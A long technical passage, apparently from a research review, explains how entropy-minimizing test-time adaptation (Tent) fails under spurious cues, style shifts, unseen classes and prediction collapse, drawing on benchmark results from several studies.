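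The waterbird on water is harmful even though the model classifies it correctly, because the update strengthens the model's reliance on the water more than on the bird. Removing every wrong prediction would therefore not make this test set safe to learn from. Keeping only the low-entropy pictures would be worse, because the only helpful picture has the highest entropy of the three.

Real test sets vary in how far the cue reverses. In the Waterbirds test data, the background has no overall relation to the class, so the difference m₊ − m₋ is closer to (1.0, 0). The landbird on water then scores −0.5 and is still harmful, but the waterbird on water scores +0.5 and becomes helpful. ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits in two colours, is closer to the full reversal. Its colour matches the class on 80% of training images but only 10% of test images. A model that used colour alone and was calibrated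 on the training data would assign its answers a probability of 0.8 but be right on only 10% of test images.

Entropy minimization doesn't always strengthen a misleading cue. *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* cites earlier theoretical work in which a model that learned from its own predictions came to ignore a spurious feature. This requires an accurate source model and test data where the feature is no longer correlated with the label. The paper describes these two requirements as too strict to be practical. Similarly, if the two-feature model's weights were 3 for shape and 1 for background, it would classify the landbird on water correctly, and the entropy step would raise the weight on shape.

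The proposition is limited because it measures harm by the gap between average logits, which can shrink without changing any prediction. It also treats the network as one linear layer whose weights adapt, whereas Tent freezes the last layer and rescales the features inside the network. In the two-feature model, rescaling makes the problem worse because a feature's effective weight then changes in proportion to θ² times its value, so each unit of background counts nine times as much as a unit of shape. Whether a deep network behaves this way depends on how separately its channels represent bird and background, and we can't determine that from the algebra.

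### Drawings and other changes of style

*What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) tests models on drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, which has about 50 sketches for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. These drawings mostly lack colour and texture, so they suit a model that recognizes objects by shape. But according to *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (2025), networks rely heavily on small local patches, sometimes so heavily that they ignore overall shape.

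Suppose an artist draws a duck in ink and shades it with close parallel lines. The model's features for feathers, brown plumage and rippled water are weak or absent, while those for fine stripes are strong. If stripes appeared mainly on zebras in the training photographs, the drawing's representation moves towards the zebra region. Other drawings in the same style move in a similar direction, so the errors don't scatter around the decision boundary as they do under light noise.

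Nothing built into the model makes it less certain as a picture gets further from the training data, either. In the earlier duck and gull example, the ducks centred on +2 with a standard deviation of 1. A picture at +6 is far from nearly every training duck, but the prediction's entropy is even lower than at +2 because the picture is further from the boundary. Anything that moves a drawing far from the boundary can therefore produce a confident answer.

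Adding the same constant to every logit leaves entropy unchanged but changes the energy, −ln Σ exp(z_k), which some researchers use as a rough measure of how unlike the training data an input is. For example, the logits (4, 0, 0) and (1, −3, −3) give identical probabilities and entropy, but their energies differ by 3. *Rethinking Entropy in Test-Time Adaptation* concludes that minimizing entropy doesn't ensure lower energy or give a reliable estimate of how likely an input is under what the model has learned. Low entropy on a drawing is therefore not evidence that the training data included anything like it.

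#### Calibration on drawings

Recent measurements on changed styles mostly concern calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Confidence here means the largest class probability. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts the N predictions into M bins by confidence and averages the mismatch over the bins:

ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / N) × |accuracy in bin m − average confidence in bin m|

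If a model is 90% confident on every picture and right on 60% of them, its calibration error is 30%.

*Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) measured this on PACS, a collection with four styles of picture. The researchers trained each network on three styles and tested it on the fourth. Without any correction, the average errors over ten runs were:

| Test style | ResNet-50 (%) | DenseNet-121 (%) | Wide ResNet-50 (%) |
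|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 22.3 | 9.8 | 16.9 |
| Art paintings | 33.1 | 23.2 | 29.9 |
| Cartoons | 25.1 | 18.4 | 25.4 |
| Sketches | 23.1 | 23.6 | 19.2 |

Networks trained on paintings, cartoons and sketches also make large errors on photographs, so the errors come from the change of style rather than anything peculiar to drawings. On ImageNet-Sketch, networks trained on photographs in 1,000 classes had an uncorrected error above 55%.

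The largest calibration errors, 62% to 81% depending on the network, came from networks trained on handwritten digits and tested on photographed house numbers. If an 81% error is entirely overconfidence, the network's average confidence was at least 81% and its accuracy was at most 19%. Tent raised the error rate on a very similar task, and these figures suggest that its confident predictions there were unreliable.

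Temperature scaling, a common correction, divides all logits by one constant chosen on labelled data from the training styles. It barely changed the results. For the ResNet-50 on sketches, the calibration error rose from 23.1% to 23.4%. Calibrating on labelled sketches reduced it to 1.5%, but test-time adaptation has no such labels.

Entropy can rank pictures correctly even when a model is poorly calibrated. Suppose half the sketches get a confidence of 95% and are right 50% of the time, while the other half get 60% and are right 20% of the time. The calibration error is 42.5%, yet the more confident predictions are still more accurate. The PACS and ImageNet-Sketch figures therefore show that confident predictions on drawings are wrong far more often than their probabilities imply, but not that the ranking reverses, as it does in the worst group of Waterbirds. Even with the correct ranking,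 an adaptation method that learns from the more confident half of the sketches in this example would be learning from predictions that are wrong half the time.

A model's training affects how overconfident it is on new styles. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks. One task, DomainNet, uses photographs in 345 classes for training and clipart, infographics, paintings, quick drawings and sketches for testing. Across the eight tasks, networks that started from foundation models (large networks already trained on broad data) were much better calibrated under shift than networks trained from scratch. After a further test, Roschewitz and colleagues attributed this to the earlier training and not to the size of the networks.

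Roschewitz and colleagues also found that combining label smoothing with entropy regularization gave networks trained from scratch the lowest uncorrected calibration error under shift on seven of the eight tasks. Label smoothing replaces the all-or-nothing training label with a slightly softened one. Entropy regularization rewards the network for higher entropy during training, whereas Tent lowers entropy after deployment. But the combination often made calibration worse on data like the training set.

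Entropy minimization can also create overconfidence when the shift is only a corruption. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Tent was run on CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise, calibration error rose steadily to about three times its initial value. On drawings, the model is often overconfident before adaptation starts. Further entropy steps would probably widen the gap between confidence and accuracy unless accuracy rises as fast as confidence, though the CIFAR-10 experiment didn't test this.

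Re-estimating the normalization statistics may still correct part of a style change. Nam and colleagues, following earlier research on style transfer, describe style by the mean and standard deviation of each channel in the early layers. Re-estimation resets these quantities, averaged over the batch, so it should remove some of the difference between a photograph and a drawing. It can't supply colour or texture that the drawing never had.

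### Unseen classes

When a bird classifier receives a photograph of a tractor, every label it can output is wrong, so greater confidence in any of them is an error.

Such a picture violates an assumption that entropy minimization depends on. Zhou and Levine (2021), in *Training on Test Data with Bayesian Adaptation for Covariate Shift*, made it explicit by writing the method as a form of Bayesian inference. Unlabelled pictures are informative only under some added assumption, as in Grandvalet and Bengio's work. Here the assumption takes the form of a prior belief about the classifier's weights θ, a statement of which weights are plausible before seeing any labels:

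prior(θ) ∝ μ(θ) exp(−α H)

Here H is the classifier's average entropy on the test pictures, α sets how strong the belief is, and μ(θ) covers everything else known about the weights. The formula favours weights that give confident answers. Zhou and Levine justify it by assuming that each test picture has one clear label, as when a classifier of cars and bicycles receives only pictures that contain one or the other.

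The landbird on water satisfies this assumption because it has a clear label on the list, and a confident answer would be appropriate if it were correct. The assumption is false for the tractor, so a better model wouldn't fix the objective.

Unseen classes overlap with known ones in entropy, so a method cannot reliably set them aside by picking out high-entropy images. *Towards Robust Multimodal Open-set Test-time Adaptation via Adaptive Entropy-aware Optimization* (2025) plotted the entropy of known and unknown samples batch by batch, for models that combine several kinds of input. The two ranges overlapped considerably before any adaptation, and Tent then narrowed the gap by lowering the entropy of both. *Unified Entropy Optimization for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) describes the same loss of separation for image classifiers.

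Corruption is one reason for the overlap. *Uncertainty-Aware Prototype Learning for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* points out that unknown classes may arrive under the same degraded conditions as known ones. Suppose a model gives a duck (a known class) in thick fog the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and gives a tractor (an unknown class) the same three numbers. The model is uncertain about the duck because the fog hides it, and about the tractor because it resembles no known class in particular. A good update would make the model more confident about the duck and less confident about the tractor, but both predictions have an entropy of 1.03.

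The update from the tractor image also affects predictions for bird images with similar features, such as geese in a ploughed field, because all images share the same scales and shifts. Entropy gradients are largest at intermediate confidence, so a tractor image the model is half certain about can change the weights more than an image of a duck it already recognizes.

Some methods therefore lower entropy on pictures they judge known and raise it on those they judge unknown. This depends on telling the two apart, which the overlap makes difficult. Zhao and colleagues also found that the two objectives interfere with each other and reduce overall performance. A foggy duck and a foggy tractor pass through the same layers and share the features that fog produces, so an update that makes the model more certain about one can easily make it more certain about the other.

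## How predictions collapse onto a few classes

Scattered errors partly cancel out in an update, because one picture pushes the shared weights towards "gull" and another towards "owl". When a shift makes the model put many pictures in the same wrong class, their contributions add up, and adaptation can end in collapse. *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (Hoang, Vo and Do, 2023) defines a model as collapsed when its probability of predicting some class has fallen to zero, although that class still occurs in the data. By this definition, a 1,000-class model has collapsed if it stops predicting one class that still occurs. *CAMA* (Kang and Guo, 2026) instead counts a run as collapsed when one class receives more than half of all predictions.

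Collapse can severely reduce accuracy in one test condition but not in another. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) reports that Tent reached 69.8% accuracy on ImageNet-C images with changed brightness but only 1.48% on images with fog, compared with the 0.1% it would score by giving every image the same answer.

### Merged clusters and skewed predictions

In the earlier example with one feature, the ducks were centred on +2, the gulls on −2, and the boundary was at 0. Both clusters have a standard deviation of 1. Suppose fog moves the duck cluster to 0 and leaves the gulls where they were. The last layer is frozen, so the boundary stays at 0 and now runs through the middle of the ducks. The model labels 98% of the gulls and 50% of the ducks as gulls, so 74% of its predictions are gulls, although gulls make up only half of the pictures.

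This gap is the prediction skew. It appears when a shift moves one cluster further than the other, or moves both in the same direction. Random scatter doesn't produce it when the classes are equally common and equally spread out, because as many ducks cross to the gull side as gulls to the duck side.

Nielen and colleagues argue that collapse starts before any adaptation. They projected the features of medical images onto two dimensions and found that the clusters of different classes had partly merged under the shift. In the failure they show, more than half of the tumour images were already in the region for normal tissue. Such projections distort distances, so they are only suggestive evidence of how far the clusters overlap.

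Kang and Guo measured something similar without a projection in CLIP, a model that classifies a picture by comparing its features with those of a short text for each class. They averaged the cosine between the feature vectors of different pictures, which is 1 when all the vectors point the same way. The average was 0.79 on clean CIFAR-10 pictures and 0.92 after heavy Gaussian noise. Across the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C, those that brought the features closer together also lowered the unadapted model's accuracy more (correlation 0.91).

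### The feedback loop

Once the predictions are skewed, each round of entropy minimization can increase the skew:

1. The model labels 74% of a batch as gulls, including half of the ducks.
2. The update tightens the gulls and the misplaced ducks as one group, because their features are similar.
3. Through the shared scales and shifts, the update also moves ducks that are just on the correct side of the boundary. Some of them cross over.
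4. The next batch passes through the changed network, which labels more than 74% of it as gulls. The next update is therefore more lopsided.

The gull share can grow only through the third step, since an entropy step acting directly on the logits never changes a predicted class.

The loop doesn't always run to the end, and a small calculation shows why. Suppose that the gull logit is 2 above the duck logit for every picture labelled "gull" and 2 below it for every picture labelled "duck". Adaptation can change a single number b, which it adds to the gull logit of every picture. If a is the gull logit's lead and p the gull probability, the entropy changes with a at the rate

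dH/da = −a p (1 − p)

At the start, each gull-labelled picture pushes b up with a strength of 0.21, and each duck-labelled picture pushes it down with the same strength. If there are equal numbers of each, b stays at 0, but if there are more gull labels, it rises. As b rises, predictions on the duck-labelled pictures become less certain, and these pictures at first push b down harder. Predictions on the gull-labelled pictures become nearly certain, and these pictures push b up less.

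If 55% of the labels are "gull", the two sides balance when b reaches about 0.4, and no picture changes class. If 65% are "gull", the upward push stays stronger throughout. Once b passes 2, the model labels every picture as a gull, and every picture pushes in the same direction. The outcome switches from balance to collapse when about 59% of the labels are "gull".

The same arithmetic applies if 65% of the pictures really are gulls. The entropy loss depends only on the predictions, so it is the same whether the skew comes from distribution shift or from a true surplus of one class. The 59% figure is specific to this example. A real network has thousands of scale and shift parameters, and adjusting them can also separate merged clusters, which a single added number can't do.

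### Class shares before and after adaptation

Nielen and colleagues recorded how often a ResNet-50 with group normalization predicted each class before and after entropy minimization. They counted predictions on the 20% of each test set that they held out from adaptation. Two test sets come from ImageNet-C and two from Camelyon, a collection of small lymph-node tissue images, labelled "normal" or "tumour", from breast cancer patients at five hospitals. The hospitals differ in stains, scanners and laboratory procedures, and the Camelyon model was trained only on images from hospital 2.

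| Test data | Class | True share (%) | Predicted share before (%) | Predicted share after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, Gaussian noise, level 3 | Christmas stocking | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| ImageNet-C, fog, level 5 | Geyser | 0.2 | 25.5 | 99.3 |
| Camelyon, hospital 4 | Normal | 49.8 | 62.8 | 52.4 |
| Camelyon, hospital 5 | Normal | 49.6 | 85.0 | 100.0 |

The source model labelled about 2,550 of the 10,000 held-out pictures in the fog set as geysers, although only about 20 were. The adapted model labelled about 9,930 as geysers. Nielen and colleagues suggest that fog makes pictures look like geysers, which is plausible but untested. In a separate run on the same corruption, predictions converged on one class within a few hundred batches of 64 pictures. Under the milder Gaussian noise, the most frequently predicted class after adaptation, "Christmas stocking", made up only 0.3% of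 predictions.

The Camelyon results allow a closer comparison because the source model, the method and the two classes are the same for both hospitals, and the true class shares are nearly equal in each. On both hospitals, the model predicted "normal" too often before adaptation. Entropy minimization almost removed this skew on hospital 4 but turned it into complete collapse on hospital 5, so it doesn't amplify every initial skew. The results fit a threshold between 62.8% and 85%, as in the calculation with b, but two hospitals are too few to establish one.

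They also can't establish Nielen and colleagues' claim that the skew is the cause, because the source model was much less accurate on hospital 5. Its balanced accuracy there, the average of its accuracies on the two classes, was 64.2%, and the skew alone limits that figure to about 65%. If the model called 85% of the images normal when only 49.6% were, it must have missed at least 70% of the tumours. Even with every normal image classified correctly, the average of the two accuracies could then be at most 65%.

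A model can be inaccurate without its predictions being skewed. One that mislabelled 36% of the normal images and 36% of the tumours would be as inaccurate as the model on hospital 5, but its predicted class shares would be close to the true ones. Comparing how the two models adapt would show whether skew affects adaptation beyond the errors that come with it. The hospital comparison includes no such model, and the hospitals may also differ in other relevant ways.

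Tent also collapsed on hospital pairs other than the one in the table. Using each of the five hospitals in turn as the source gives 20 source-target pairs, and Tent's balanced accuracy fell to about 50%, the level of guessing, on a substantial fraction of them.

### Why a constant prediction minimizes the loss

Suppose a batch has one picture each of a duck, a gull and an owl. A perfect and fully certain classifier assigns a probability of 1 to the correct class for each picture, so its average prediction entropy is 0. A classifier that assigns "gull" a probability of 1 for all three pictures also has an average entropy of 0. Entropy can't be negative, so both classifiers reach the lowest possible loss, even though the second gets only one picture right.

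The two cases differ in their average prediction, which is one third for each class in the first and entirely "gull" in the second. Tent's loss averages the entropies of the individual predictions and does not include the entropy of the average prediction. The likelihood term in Grandvalet and Bengio's objective, which Tent omits, would have heavily penalized predicting the same class for every input.

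Some networks can also easily reach a state where they give the same answer for every picture. In many vision transformers, a common alternative to the ResNet design, the last normalization layer feeds the classifier directly. Its output is x′ = γx̄ + β. If every γ is 0, the output is β for every picture, and if β is also a long vector pointing towards the weights of the gull class, the model is almost certain that everything is a gull. The entropy gradient vanishes at certainty, so entropy minimization does not move the model away once it gets there.

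#### A lower bound on the winning class

Kang and Guo proved how strongly low entropy forces concentration once all pictures agree on the top class. Let L be the average entropy of a batch of B pictures. If every picture has the same most probable class k, the average probability of that class is at least

p̄_k ≥ exp(−L)

The proof has three steps:

1. For any single prediction, every ln p_j is at most ln p_max, where p_max is the largest probability. Entropy is the weighted average of the values −ln p_j, so H ≥ −ln p_max. Rearranged, this is p_max ≥ exp(−H).
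2. Class k is the most probable one for every picture i, so its probability there is at least exp(−H_i). Averaging over the batch gives p̄_k ≥ (1/B) Σ_i exp(−H_i).
3. The function exp(−x) is convex, meaning that it curves upwards. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average, so (1/B) Σ_i exp(−H_i) ≥ exp(−L).

For example, entropies of 0 and 0.2 give exp(−H) values of 1 and 0.819, which average 0.909. Their mean entropy is 0.1, and exp(−0.1) is 0.905. When the average entropy L is 0.1, the winning class therefore has an average probability of at least 0.905. This lower bound is 0.368 at L = 1 and 0.990 at L = 0.01. As the loss goes to 0, the average probability of the winning class must go to 1.

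The condition that every picture has the same top class is strong. Kang and Guo derive it from the squeezing of the features. If all feature vectors lie close enough to one shared direction, the class whose text best matches that direction ranks first for every picture. In their own data, however, CLIP does not meet this condition before adaptation. On the CIFAR-10-C corruptions where Tent made CLIP collapse, the unadapted model's average accuracy was 43.7%. If every picture had had the same top class, accuracy would have been 10%, because the ten classes are equally common.

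The bound therefore explains only the last stage of collapse. If a quarter of the pictures have "geyser" as their top class, making those predictions certain guarantees the class an average probability of only 0.25 across all pictures. Reaching 99.3% requires pictures with other top classes to switch to "geyser".

In Kang and Guo's experiments, Tent collapsed on at least some corruptions for six of seven CLIP-type models. In those cases, one class received between 61% and 96% of the predictions, averaged for each model, although its true share was 10%. Before adaptation, the models' accuracy on the same corruptions ranged from 35.1% to 73.8%.

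### Two shortcuts to low entropy

Before a model starts predicting the same class for every image, it can lower its entropy in ways that teach it nothing about the images. *ZeroSiam* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) identified two such shortcuts and tracked them while Tent adapted a ResNet-50 with group normalization to ImageNet-C snow at severity level 5.

One way to lower entropy is to make all the logits larger. The logits 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, with an entropy of 0.83. Doubling them to 4, 2 and 0 gives 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 and lowers the entropy to 0.44. The order of the classes hasn't changed, so accuracy stays the same, but the model becomes overconfident and the falling loss gives the false impression that it is learning.

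The other shortcut is to align the logits of all pictures with one dominant class, and this does change predictions. The researchers measured it by "center dominance", which compares the length of the average logit vector ū with the length of a single picture's logit vector u:

center dominance = |ū| / |u|

If one picture has the logits (2, −2) and another has (−2, 2), the average of the logits is (0, 0) and the ratio is 0. If both have (2, −2), the ratio is 1. A high ratio means that most of each prediction is the same regardless of what the picture shows.

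Under Tent, the logit vectors grew rapidly in length, center dominance kept rising, and the model collapsed. The calculation with b is an extreme case of this alignment, since it adds the same amount to one class for every picture. The measurements don't show whether one shortcut leads to the other. Larger logits alone aren't a sign of failure, because successfully sharpening the predictions usually increases them.

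### The gradient norm during collapse

In *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023) studied collapse by running Tent on a ResNet-50 with group normalization, using randomly ordered ImageNet-C images with Gaussian noise. For each batch, they recorded the predicted classes and the gradient norm, the overall size of the gradient across all the weights Tent can change.

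At severity level 5, the predictions narrowed until nearly every image had the same label. The gradient norm rose sharply as this began, then fell almost to zero. At level 3, the predictions stayed varied and the norm remained steady. The model used group normalization, which doesn't depend on the batch, so unreliable batch statistics can't explain the collapse.

The fall to zero occurs because the entropy gradient vanishes when predictions are certain. Here the model had converged to predicting the same class for every input, although a small gradient often means that training has reached a good solution.

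Researchers disagree about what the spike means. Niu and colleagues thought it showed that some noisy pictures produce very large gradients, which cause the model to collapse. To test this, Nielen and colleagues ranked pictures by the size of the gradient each produced in the source model, then adapted the model separately on subsets from different parts of the ranking. The results were about the same for all subsets. Pictures with small gradients still led to collapse where adaptation had failed before, and pictures with large gradients did no harm where it had succeeded. Nielen and colleagues concluded that collapse causes the spike.

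Their experiment rules out the idea that collapse depends on pictures whose gradients are large from the start. It is weaker evidence about pictures whose gradients become large during adaptation, because the ranking came from the unadapted model. The loop itself could produce a spike, since entropy gradients are largest at intermediate confidence and many pictures pass through that range as they change class. Neither group tested this explanation.

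#### An earlier warning in the features

In a later study, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Adapt in the Wild*, looked for signs of collapse in the features. They averaged the feature vectors of a batch, passed the average through the last layer, and computed what they call inequity:

I = ln C − H(p′)

Here p′ is the prediction for the average feature vector. If the model treats all classes alike, an average over many classes shouldn't resemble any one of them, so the prediction is close to uniform and I is close to 0. If the model assigns the average to one class with certainty, I reaches its maximum, ln C.

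They also measured redundancy, the degree to which different features rise and fall together from picture to picture. Before adaptation, inequity and redundancy both increased with each severity level of Gaussian noise. During adaptation at level 5, inequity grew at an increasing rate early on, while redundancy was stable and accuracy was still improving. Redundancy rose sharply only when the model collapsed. At level 3, both stayed within a stable range.

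This supports the claim that the bias towards certain classes exists before adaptation and grows before the model visibly fails. It doesn't separate the effect of the bias from that of low accuracy, since stronger noise increases both the bias and the number of errors.

### Slow collapse

Fog at level 5 can ruin a model within a few hundred batches, but collapse can also build up over a long run. Hoang and colleagues studied a simple classifier that stores a mean and a variance for each of two classes. It labels new data, then uses those labels to update each class's mean and variance. Unlike Tent, it does not minimize entropy, and it moves the boundary instead of the data.

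Take gulls at −2 and ducks at +2 again, in equal numbers, and let ε be the share of gull-labelled pictures that are really ducks. The average position of the gull-labelled pictures is

(1 − ε) × (−2) + ε × 2 = −2 + 4ε

With an error rate of ε = 0.2, the stored gull mean moves gradually from −2 to −1.2 and stops there. When ε reaches 0.5, every picture has the label "gull", the gull mean is 0, and the variance has grown from 1 to 5, so one cluster covers all the data. A constant error rate therefore causes only limited bias, and collapse requires an error rate that keeps rising. Hoang and colleagues set the error rate themselves by flipping labels, so their model shows what rising errors lead to but not why errors rise in a real network.

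They then tested whether a real method degrades when conditions repeat, as day and night do for a surveillance camera. They ran RoTTA, an adaptation method designed for changing conditions, over the CIFAR-10-C test set 20 times. Its error was below the source model's for the first few passes, then climbed and soon exceeded it. Press and colleagues had seen no decline in accuracy with Tent on CIFAR-10 even after 100 million images, but they used a different method and ordered the data differently.

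A single pass over a test set can miss a slow collapse, and averaging accuracy over all predictions made during adaptation, as most studies do, can hide a late one. A model that classifies half of the first 40,000 images correctly and then collapses to 0.1% accuracy on the last 10,000 still averages 40%. Nielen and colleagues measured an average of 31.4% for an unadapted ResNet-50 with group normalization on ImageNet-C at level 5, so the collapsed model would look like an improvement. They therefore scored the medical models after adaptation had ended, on images that the models had not adapted to.

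## Whether low source accuracy explains the failures

These failures may occur because the source model makes too many mistakes to learn from its own predictions. Rusak and colleagues suggest this explanation for the test sets on which their own adaptation failed. It would also fit Tent's collapse on hospital 5 in Camelyon, where the source model was much less accurate than on hospital 4. If this were right, estimating a model's accuracy on new data would be enough to decide whether to adapt it.

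### Weak models that got worse

The digit experiments by Wang and colleagues support the explanation that low source accuracy causes the failures. When a model trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) had to classify photographed house numbers (SVHN), Tent raised its error from 71.3% to 79.8%. The task is learnable, since two methods that kept training on the labelled handwritten digits during adaptation reached errors of 45.5% and 38.7%. Tent learns only from the model's own predictions, and most of those were wrong.

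However, Tent removed almost half of the errors on MNIST but only 7% of those on MNIST-M, a harder variant on which the source model had an error rate of 39.7%.

Results across corruption strengths are similar. Niu and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 with group normalization on Gaussian noise. Tent raised its accuracy from 54.5% to 59.1% at severity level 3, but lowered it from 17.9% to 2.6% at level 5. In both tests, the images arrived one class at a time. Tent also raised accuracy at level 3 and lowered it at level 5 when the images arrived in random order.

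Across the 15 corruptions at level 5, with the data again in class order, Tent made this model worse on all eight where the model's source accuracy was below 28%. On the other seven, it helped on four and hurt on three. For this network, low source accuracy reliably predicted that Tent would do harm, but higher accuracy didn't guarantee that it would help.

Rusak and colleagues' ImageNet-D covers a wider range, from photographs that resemble the training data to quick doodles. They adapted three networks with self-learning, their term for a family of methods that includes entropy minimization and training on the model's own predicted labels. The table gives accuracy before and after adaptation.

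| Style | ResNet-50 (%) | ResNet-50 trained for robustness (%) | EfficientNet-L2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 59.9 → 62.7 | 60.8 → 63.5 | 70.8 → 72.1 |
| Paintings | 34.9 → 42.2 | 41.3 → 46.6 | 57.3 → 59.1 |
| Clipart | 24.0 → 36.4 | 31.6 → 43.0 | 55.0 → 62.1 |
| Sketches | 18.0 → 27.0 | 24.8 → 38.7 | 43.6 → 48.5 |
| Infographics | 10.4 → 14.9 | 11.9 → 16.8 | 22.1 → 5.7 |
| Quick drawings | 0.8 → 0.2 | 1.8 → 0.9 | 1.6 → 0.6 |

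On quick drawings, none of the three networks reached 2% accuracy before adaptation, and adaptation made all of them worse. Rusak and colleagues think the predicted labels were too poor to learn from, which is hard to dispute when accuracy is that low.

Low source accuracy doesn't explain the results on infographics. EfficientNet-L2, a far larger network trained with 300 million extra images, started with about twice the accuracy of the two ResNets, but it lost three quarters of that accuracy during adaptation while the ResNets improved. Too many passes over the data can't be the reason, because Rusak and colleagues gave EfficientNet-L2 only one pass to save computing time. The networks differ in design and training, so this is not a controlled comparison, but no single accuracy threshold separates the gains from the losses in the table.

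### Similar accuracy, opposite outcomes

A ResNet-50 with batch normalization correctly classifies only 2.2% of ImageNet pictures with Gaussian noise at level 5. Tent raises this to 29.2% when the pictures come in random order with one corruption at a time. Niu and colleagues report that in the same kind of test, average accuracy over all 15 corruptions rises from 18.0% to 42.6%.

This is a weaker counterexample than it seems. Tent also re-estimates the normalization statistics, so entropy minimization never has to work with the model at 2.2% accuracy. Wang and colleagues' figures for CIFAR-100-C at severity level 5 separate the two effects. Re-estimating the statistics alone cut the error from the source model's 67.2% to 42.6%, so the model was already right on more than half of the images before entropy minimization had any effect. Tent reduced the error further, to 37.3%.

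The CIFAR-100 model and the house-number model also start with similar errors, 67.2% and 71.3%, and end very differently. But the CIFAR-100 model starts much further above chance. Its 33% accuracy among 100 classes is 33 times better than guessing, while the house-number model's 29% among ten digits is less than three times better.

Networks with group or layer normalization allow a cleaner test because their normalization statistics don't depend on the batch, so nothing corrects the features before the entropy step. The next table pairs corruptions from Niu and colleagues' tests on ImageNet-C at severity level 5. They tested ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with layer normalization, only with the images sorted by class.

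| Model | Corruption | Source accuracy (%) | After Tent, class order (%) | After Tent, one image at a time (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | Gaussian noise | 9.4 | 32.7 | 42.2 |
| Vision transformer | Shot noise | 6.7 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Vision transformer | Glass blur | 23.4 | 52.3 | 48.2 |
| Vision transformer | Frost | 26.3 | 12.0 | 16.9 |
| ResNet-50, group norm | Pixelation | 28.4 | 49.4 | 49.2 |
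| ResNet-50, group norm | Fog | 33.6 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| ConvNeXt | Pixelation | 39.2 | 68.4 | – |
| ConvNeXt | Frost | 58.3 | 5.3 | – |

The results for the two noises might still fit a source-accuracy threshold between 6.7% and 9.4%. The other pairs can't fit any threshold, because Tent improved the corruption with the lower source accuracy and damaged the one with the higher. Both corruptions in a pair were tested in the same kind of stream, so class order doesn't explain the difference either. The size of a gain varies between runs. In a second set of tests, entropy minimization raised the transformer's accuracy on Gaussian noise to only 21.2%, but accuracy on shot noise again ended below 2%.

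Low source accuracy doesn't explain the failures under milder corruption either. At level 3, with images presented in class order, Tent cut ConvNeXt's accuracy on snow from 63.2% to 22.6% but raised it on glass blur, the model's worst corruption, from 36.6% to 61.6%.

Low source accuracy also doesn't explain why Tent helped one network and harmed another. Over the 15 corruptions at severity level 5, the vision transformer and the group-normalized ResNet-50 had almost equal average source accuracies, 29.9% and 30.6%. When images arrived in class order, Tent raised the transformer's average to 47.3% but lowered the ResNet's to 22.0%. Nor does low source accuracy make failure inevitable. On the fog images, the same ResNet-50 reached 50.1% with SAR, a modified form of Tent, compared with 1.8% with Tent.

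### Other predictors of failure

#### Fresh normalization statistics

For batch-normalized networks, the success of entropy minimization depends more on whether normalization statistics recomputed on the test data restore useful features than on the model's accuracy with the stored statistics. Rusak and colleagues compared two versions of a small network on CIFAR-10-C. Entropy minimization reduced the error of the batch-normalized version from 25.8% to 13.1%, but reduced that of the group-normalized version only from 18.6% to 18.0%.

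Normalizing with statistics computed from the test batch can also reduce accuracy. When a batch of 64 images contains only ducks, subtracting the batch mean removes much of what identifies a duck. In Niu and colleagues' class-ordered test, the accuracy of a batch-normalized ResNet-50 on images with changed brightness began at 59.0% and ended at 5.0%.

Mixing all 15 corruptions at level 5 distorts the statistics in another way, because one mean and one standard deviation can't suit both fog and noise. Tent then reached 2.3% with batches of 64 and 16.4% with batches of 1,024, both below the source accuracy of 18.0%. Niu and colleagues attribute the improvement with larger batches to more accurate estimates of the statistics.

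These failures are weak evidence about whether low-entropy predictions are correct. But they are a reason for anyone using Tent with batch normalization to first check the effect of re-estimating the normalization statistics alone.

#### Prediction skew before adaptation

Skewed predictions are the best available explanation for the fog result, since the group-normalized ResNet-50 labelled a quarter of the fog images as geysers before any adaptation. When Nielen and colleagues gave less weight to the classes that the model predicted most often, the same source model no longer collapsed on fog. Its initial accuracy was unchanged, so low accuracy alone can't have caused the collapse.

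Kang and Guo likewise trace collapse in CLIP-type models to a bias in the predicted classes that entropy minimization amplifies. It is less certain how well this skew predicts failure in advance. A direct test would measure it on both fog and pixelation, but Nielen and colleagues report class shares only for fog, one mild noise and two hospitals. Some skew is also harmless. Rusak and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 tends to label clipart and paintings as "comic book", infographics as "website" and sketches as "envelope", but their ResNet-50 still improved on all four styles.

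#### Learning rate and number of steps

Source accuracy is a property of the model and the data, but whether adaptation fails also depends on how long it runs and how large its steps are. Press and colleagues found that accuracy under Tent usually rises before it falls, so whether a run counts as a success depends partly on when it stops.

Niu and colleagues' mixed stream of 750,000 images fits this. At level 3, Tent lowered the group-normalized ResNet-50's accuracy from 54.0% to 33.1% on the mixed stream, although it slightly raised the model's average accuracy when each corruption came separately. But the mixed stream differs from the separate runs in more than length, and Tent raised the vision transformer's accuracy from 53.8% to 70.2% on the same stream.

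Rusak and colleagues report that the learning rate and the stopping point are the most critical settings, and that entropy minimization collapsed after enough passes over the data. They chose both settings using labeled data from four extra corruptions. Niu and colleagues reduced Tent's learning rate in proportion to the batch size because a fixed rate often failed. A model that appears too inaccurate to adapt may therefore just be adapting too fast or for too long, and it is hard to tell which without labels.

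In these results, source accuracy is a useful warning only when it is very low, as on the quick drawings. At higher accuracies, the type of normalization, the skew and the amount of adaptation can each reverse the outcome.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Even a rough warning depends on knowing the accuracy, which normally requires labels. The model's average confidence can be computed without labels, but it is a poor estimate of accuracy under distribution shift. In Press and colleagues' tests, it differed from a ResNet-50's true accuracy by 26 percentage points on average, and by 54 on infographics.

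#### Weighted flips

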